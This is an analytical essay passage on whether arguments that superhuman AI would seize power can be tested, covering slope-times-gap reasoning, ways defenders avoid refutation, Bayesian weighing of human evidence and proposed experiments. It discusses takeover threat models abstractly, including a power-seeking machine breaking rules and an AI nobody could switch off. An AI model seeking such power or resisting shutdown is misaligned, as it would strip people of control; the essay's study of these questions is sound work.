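One number describes human ability tolerably well because scores on different tests correlate, though the correlations may be weaker among the ablest people. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes how the psychologist Charles Spearman split people into two groups and found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in the less able group and 0.47 in the more able group. If the pattern is real, the ablest people are also the hardest to rank with one number. But abler groups often vary less in ability, which would lower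 the correlations anyway, so restriction of range may explain this pattern too.

Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in programs from a 2015 video-game competition and in very simple programs he generated for artificial worlds. He didn't find it, but he also found no clear evidence that abilities are *more* closely correlated in better programs. These programs had little in common with today's language models, so it is still unclear whether AI abilities will even out as systems improve.

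The most useful number for premise 5 may be the gap in whichever necessary skill the machine is worst at. If a plan requires research, persuasion and running factories, a thousandfold lead in research helps little if the machine can't keep a factory running, unless it can pay people to do that or find a plan that doesn't require it.

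## Whether the reply can be tested

Nobody can put a single number on the gap between AI and the best humans, so people who argue from the size of the gap can choose the number themselves. This exposes defenders of the reply to the serious charge that they could explain away any finding about humans.

### Slope times gap

The charge concerns the strong conclusion, that superhuman ability would bring great power. A simple argument for it multiplies the return to ability by the capability gap:

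*power gained = slope × gap*

Suppose we measure both ability and power in standard deviations (SDs), and a machine would have to be 10 SDs above the average person in power to dominate the world. If each SD of ability brings 0.5 SDs of power, an ability gap of 20 SDs is enough. If a better study then finds that each SD of ability brings only 0.1 SDs of power, a defender can say that the ability gap is really 100 SDs.

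| Slope found among humans | Gap the defender assumes | Power gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 SDs | 10 SDs |
| 0.1 | 100 SDs | 10 SDs |
| 0.01 | 1,000 SDs | 10 SDs |

Only a slope of zero or less would refute the argument, and no study can show that a slope is exactly zero.

The argument can be tested if its defenders estimate the gap from evidence about machines instead of deriving it from the conclusion. A defender who had committed to a gap of 20 SDs would have to accept that a slope of 0.1 gives only 2 SDs of power, which about one person in 44 already has. Multiplying the two numbers also extends a human slope far beyond the human range, which line 6 of the reply rules out.

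This formula is the strongest form of the complaint that fears of superintelligence are untestable, though the critics who make that complaint don't write it out. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) come closest, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mainly its claim that AIs trained with today's methods will have alien motives. They ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and they call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, lists five assumptions for which he sees no evidence. One is that intelligence can expand without limit, which anyone who claims the gap could be any size must assume.

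### Five ways to avoid a refutation

A defender can respond to an awkward finding by enlarging the gap, redefining intelligence, invoking a threshold, blaming bottlenecks or postponing the date. Any of these could be correct, but they become evasions when the defender thinks of them only after seeing the finding.

The reader who answered Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a larger gap, with an AI "1000x more intellectually capable" than humanity, while admitting that the terms were ill-defined. Without a unit, nobody can tell when a system has a thousandfold lead or predict what a system with half that lead could do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also relies on a very large gap. The group expects AI to improve itself until it can "render all of [Narayanan and Kapoor's] 'well it can't possibly do this' calculations moot". Some limits, such as irreducible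 error, don't depend on ability, so self-improvement wouldn't make all such calculations moot. But the group expects the self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and has published separate forecasts of its speed, so other people can test its claim about the gap before any machine has seized power.

Redefining intelligence is easy because the word has a narrow and a broad sense. If a machine that outperforms every scientist gains no influence, a defender can say that it lacked the social part of intelligence. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safe one under attack. In this case the bold claim would be that a machine with brilliant test scores will gain power, and the safe one that a machine good at gaining power will gain power. Defenders can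 avoid the problem by listing the necessary skills, with a test for each, before anyone knows which of them machines will acquire. (Rao's own evidence for diminishing returns is the unimpressive lives of people with record IQs. It is weak, because the ablest people would rarely be the most successful even if returns never diminished.)

A defender who doesn't say where the threshold is can use it to explain away any flat stretch, but giving even a rough location makes the claim testable. Suppose a defender is 80 percent sure that a jump in power will come within the next ten generations of AI, and thinks it is equally likely to come in each one. If five generations pass without a jump, the defender should be only 67 percent sure, and after nine only 29 percent. A defender who stays at 80 percent by extending the ten-generation limit makes the claim untestable again.

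Blaming bottlenecks can also weaken the claim that a very intelligent machine could seize power. If regulators' insistence on trials would stop a machine cleverer than any scientist from speeding up medicine, then armies, courts and voters might stop it from taking over a country. A defender would have to explain why intelligence gets around those obstacles but not the ones in the economy. One possible reason is that a machine seeking power might break rules that a drug company has to obey.

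People who postpone their predicted date at least leave a record. In April 2025, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. By November their dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with their critics Narayanan and Kapoor. A year later one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose date had slipped from 2028 to 2030, expected superintelligence in 2027, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Other forecasts have also turned out too cautious. In January, a Planned Obsolescence writer predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the prediction already looked too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

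So the dates have moved both earlier and later, which isn't what we would expect from people who always postpone the test. Second Thoughts gives a less flattering score. The *AI 2027* authors themselves estimate that events had moved about 65 percent as fast as they predicted. At that pace, something they expected after 30 months would take 46. But AI's contribution to speeding up AI research, which they expect to create an enormous gap, was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that point.

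### How much weak human returns count

We can test the modest conclusion, that human data are poor evidence about superhuman minds, by checking whether selection weakened a particular correlation or whether the human range is narrow on a particular scale. Only the strong conclusion requires predictions about AI.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in light of evidence, can show how much human data should count. Suppose returns to ability above the human range are either large or small. If they are small, we would probably find weak returns among humans too, say with a probability of 0.9. If they are large, weak human returns would still be fairly likely, say 0.6, because humans might all be below the important thresholds. Finding weak returns among humans then favours "small" by only 1.5 to 1:

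*0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5*

Someone who gave "small" and "large" 50 percent each should move to 60 percent for "small". Someone who was 80 percent sure of "large" should still be about 73 percent sure. The fact that physicists don't run the world is therefore weak evidence against powerful superintelligence.

On the same numbers, *strong* returns among humans have a probability of 0.4 if superhuman returns are large and 0.1 if they are small, so finding them would favour "large" by 4 to 1. A defender who accepts these numbers can fairly give Einstein more weight than the physicists who have no power. But a defender who calls human data worthless is saying that weak human returns are equally likely in both cases, with a probability of, for instance, 0.9. Strong returns then have a probability of 0.1 in both cases and favour neither side.

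Critics can't make their case much stronger by adding more examples. Five independent findings that each favoured "small" by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by about 7.6 to 1. But if all five are about humans, they may all be weak for the same reason, and the fifth would then add almost nothing to the first.

### Grace's doubts about intelligence

Grace's examples include Mensa, the modest link between IQ and income, and elected representatives, who she says are only slightly cleverer than average. She also observes that writers, actors and comedians become rich and famous by displaying intelligence more often than scientists and engineers do by using it to make decisions about the world. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it ought to pay at least as well as displaying it. She grants that entertainment may simply be a winner-take-all field.

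One of her examples compares elephants with gnats. Elephants are far cleverer, but they don't rule gnats or obviously control their environment any better than gnats do. A narrow human range could not explain this, but a threshold could, as with Davis's elephant and mouse.

Grace also questions whether the more intelligent agent must win eventually. She imagines two agents: Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who starts with more control over the world. People often assume that Charlotte will end up with more control, but Grace knows of no theoretical reason why she should.

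Whether Charlotte overtakes David depends on whether her intelligence raises the rate at which her resources grow. Suppose she starts with 1 percent of all wealth and David with 99 percent, and his grows by 3 percent a year. She passes him after 97 years if hers grows by 8 percent a year, and after about 476 years if it grows by 4 percent. If she only earns a higher wage and her savings grow no faster than his, she might never catch up. Her doubt can be tested by measuring these growth rates.

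Grace's other main doubt is whether a machine somewhat cleverer than a person could quickly build better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. She makes an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. If no individual can solve a certain mathematical problem, society can't solve it either, so a machine slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of everyone. This may partly explain why AI has had such dramatic results in mathematics before doing anything comparable in industry.

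None of this persuades her that AI is safe. She thinks it's reasonable to worry about extinction, but doesn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### Whether the objection could fail

The objection should be held to the same standard as the reply. If the people who raise it would change their minds only after a machine had seized power, their view would be as hard to test as that of someone who can choose any gap.

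Narayanan, the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), predicts with Kapoor that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. News about abilities alone therefore doesn't test their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reasonably write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. That claim, and their remark that the thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological", can make the thesis seem untestable at first.

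In the joint statement, they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. An AI could prove both predictions wrong without seizing anything.

Still, they could avoid refutation in two ways. They treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so a laboratory system that could do any job, but that nobody employed, might not count. They also predict that machines won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting, but they let the people use AI tools. If an AI scores 80 and people alone score 70, people with tools could score 80 just by copying the AI's answers. A test should therefore fix in advance which tools people may use.

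Grace has a better reason for comparing AI with people who have the tools. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. The outcome of a contest for power depends on whether people have equally good AI on their side, even if the AI does all the thinking.

Patel's claim that training AI on tasks like coding does little to make it powerful is easier to test. He would be wrong if models trained mainly on technical work also became much better at getting people to follow them. AI's success at raising donations is slight evidence that he is wrong.

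Critics should also say how much power in an AI would change their minds, since power comes in degrees. Barnett and colleagues place Microsoft between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft couldn't wipe out humanity, but nobody could simply switch it off. An AI that nobody could easily switch off would be strong evidence against the objection, even if it couldn't yet dominate anyone.

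### Predictions that separate the two views

AI is passing the best humans one field at a time, so researchers can look for changes in the returns to ability just above the human range.

| Question | If returns stay large | If returns level off |
|---|---|---|
| Do results keep improving with ability? | Abler models win more cases or design better drugs | Test scores rise, but these results stall |
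| Can skill replace resources? | Abler models need less money, data or staff for the same result | The amount they need stays about the same |
| Does influence follow? | Abler models gain budgets and authority faster than weaker ones with the same rights | Influence depends on what people grant, whatever the model's ability |

Researchers could test whether skill replaces resources by having several generations of AI run small businesses with different starting budgets. Suppose one model needs $10,000 to reach a profit of $1,000 a month, and its successor needs $5,000. If the next two need $2,500 and $1,250, each generation is halving the capital required. If they need $4,800 and $4,750, progress has nearly stopped. Handicap chess measures a similar exchange of skill for resources, with pieces instead of dollars.

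Competition could hide large returns to ability. Grace imagines a world in which incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys, and everything is as it was before. Suppose an AI lawyer wins 80 percent of its cases against human lawyers. Once both sides use it, each wins half, and a comparison of law firms would suggest that legal ability makes no difference, because the range of ability is again restricted, this time among machines. A fair test therefore needs some opponents who don't have the AI.

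Grace points out that people will probably own AI systems and keep what the systems earn, so a profitable AI may make its owner powerful without gaining any power itself. To measure an AI's own influence, researchers would have to count the decisions that people let AI make without review, and see whether more capable systems get more of them under the same rules.

There is already some evidence about whether skill can be turned into money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports being told by someone that their AI was beating the stock market by 25 percent. He believes it but admits that it could be luck. If 100 unskilled traders had yearly results with an SD of 10 points, the luckiest would finish about 25 points ahead of the average. The same people reported similar success on two prediction markets, which makes luck less likely. If the result holds up, it would show that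 forecasting ability can make money, but not that the money gives the AI any authority.

Kokotajlo's record is more informative about influence. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a forecast of the world up to 2026. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about his predictions of technical progress, but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this. This favours the sceptics, though he is only one forecaster.

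### Smarter machines in a familiar world

The economy might seem a much bigger test. In a 2026 post on Noahpinion, Smith writes that humans have invented machines smarter than themselves, but "the world remains much the same." People still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. Productivity growth is decent but not amazing, and slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, suggests talking to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends. He expects the model to seem smarter, but still calls the arrival of superintelligence "kind of incremental".

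This world is less dramatic than Smith's earlier writing might have suggested. In February, Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands.

Smith's observation doesn't favour either view, because both sides had predicted it. In a joint statement in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that the world would probably still look basically the same in early 2029.

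The same people had agreed that AIs still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI has already done so. AI therefore gained this ability sooner than either side expected, while the economy has changed about as slowly as both expected. This is mild evidence that the economic return to this kind of ability is low, at least for now.

Diminishing returns to intelligence, perhaps because of a bound like Chollet's, would explain that. So would bottlenecks, slow adoption or limited autonomy, but each explanation implies different predictions.

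*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) complains that people often stop once they have identified a bottleneck, when they should go on to ask whether anyone can widen it. Its example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If bottlenecks are the problem, design times should fall sharply while total development times barely change, and a country that finds a faster way to test drugs should pull ahead. If returns to intelligence have run out, drug design itself should stop improving.

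A related explanation is slow adoption, where the delay comes from users and organisations learning what to do with AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI to electricity and argues that this kind of framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In their guide, he and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, wrote in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." Against this, a commenter on Second Thoughts argues that AI companies' "insane revenue trend" counts for more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI.

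National averages could easily hide large gains among early adopters. If all firms were the same size and 5 percent of them doubled their output per worker while the rest didn't change, the average would rise by only 5 percent. The better test is whether firms that have reorganised around AI are far ahead of similar firms that haven't. Since well-run firms may adopt AI first, the most convincing evidence would come from companies that introduce it in randomly chosen branches. If even those branches gain little after several years, slow adoption can't be the main explanation.

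Limited autonomy would mean Smith's machines are superhuman at many tasks but can't yet carry out a long, untidy job on their own. In the joint statement, both sides said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers, and a proof in Lean is about as easy to check as an answer can be. If they are right, the returns to superhuman ability in most jobs haven't been tested yet, because machines don't have that ability.

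Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If limited autonomy is holding the economy back, productivity growth should speed up as agents start to pass the tests and companies leave them to work alone. If growth stays at its old pace even then, limited autonomy will no longer explain Smith's observation.
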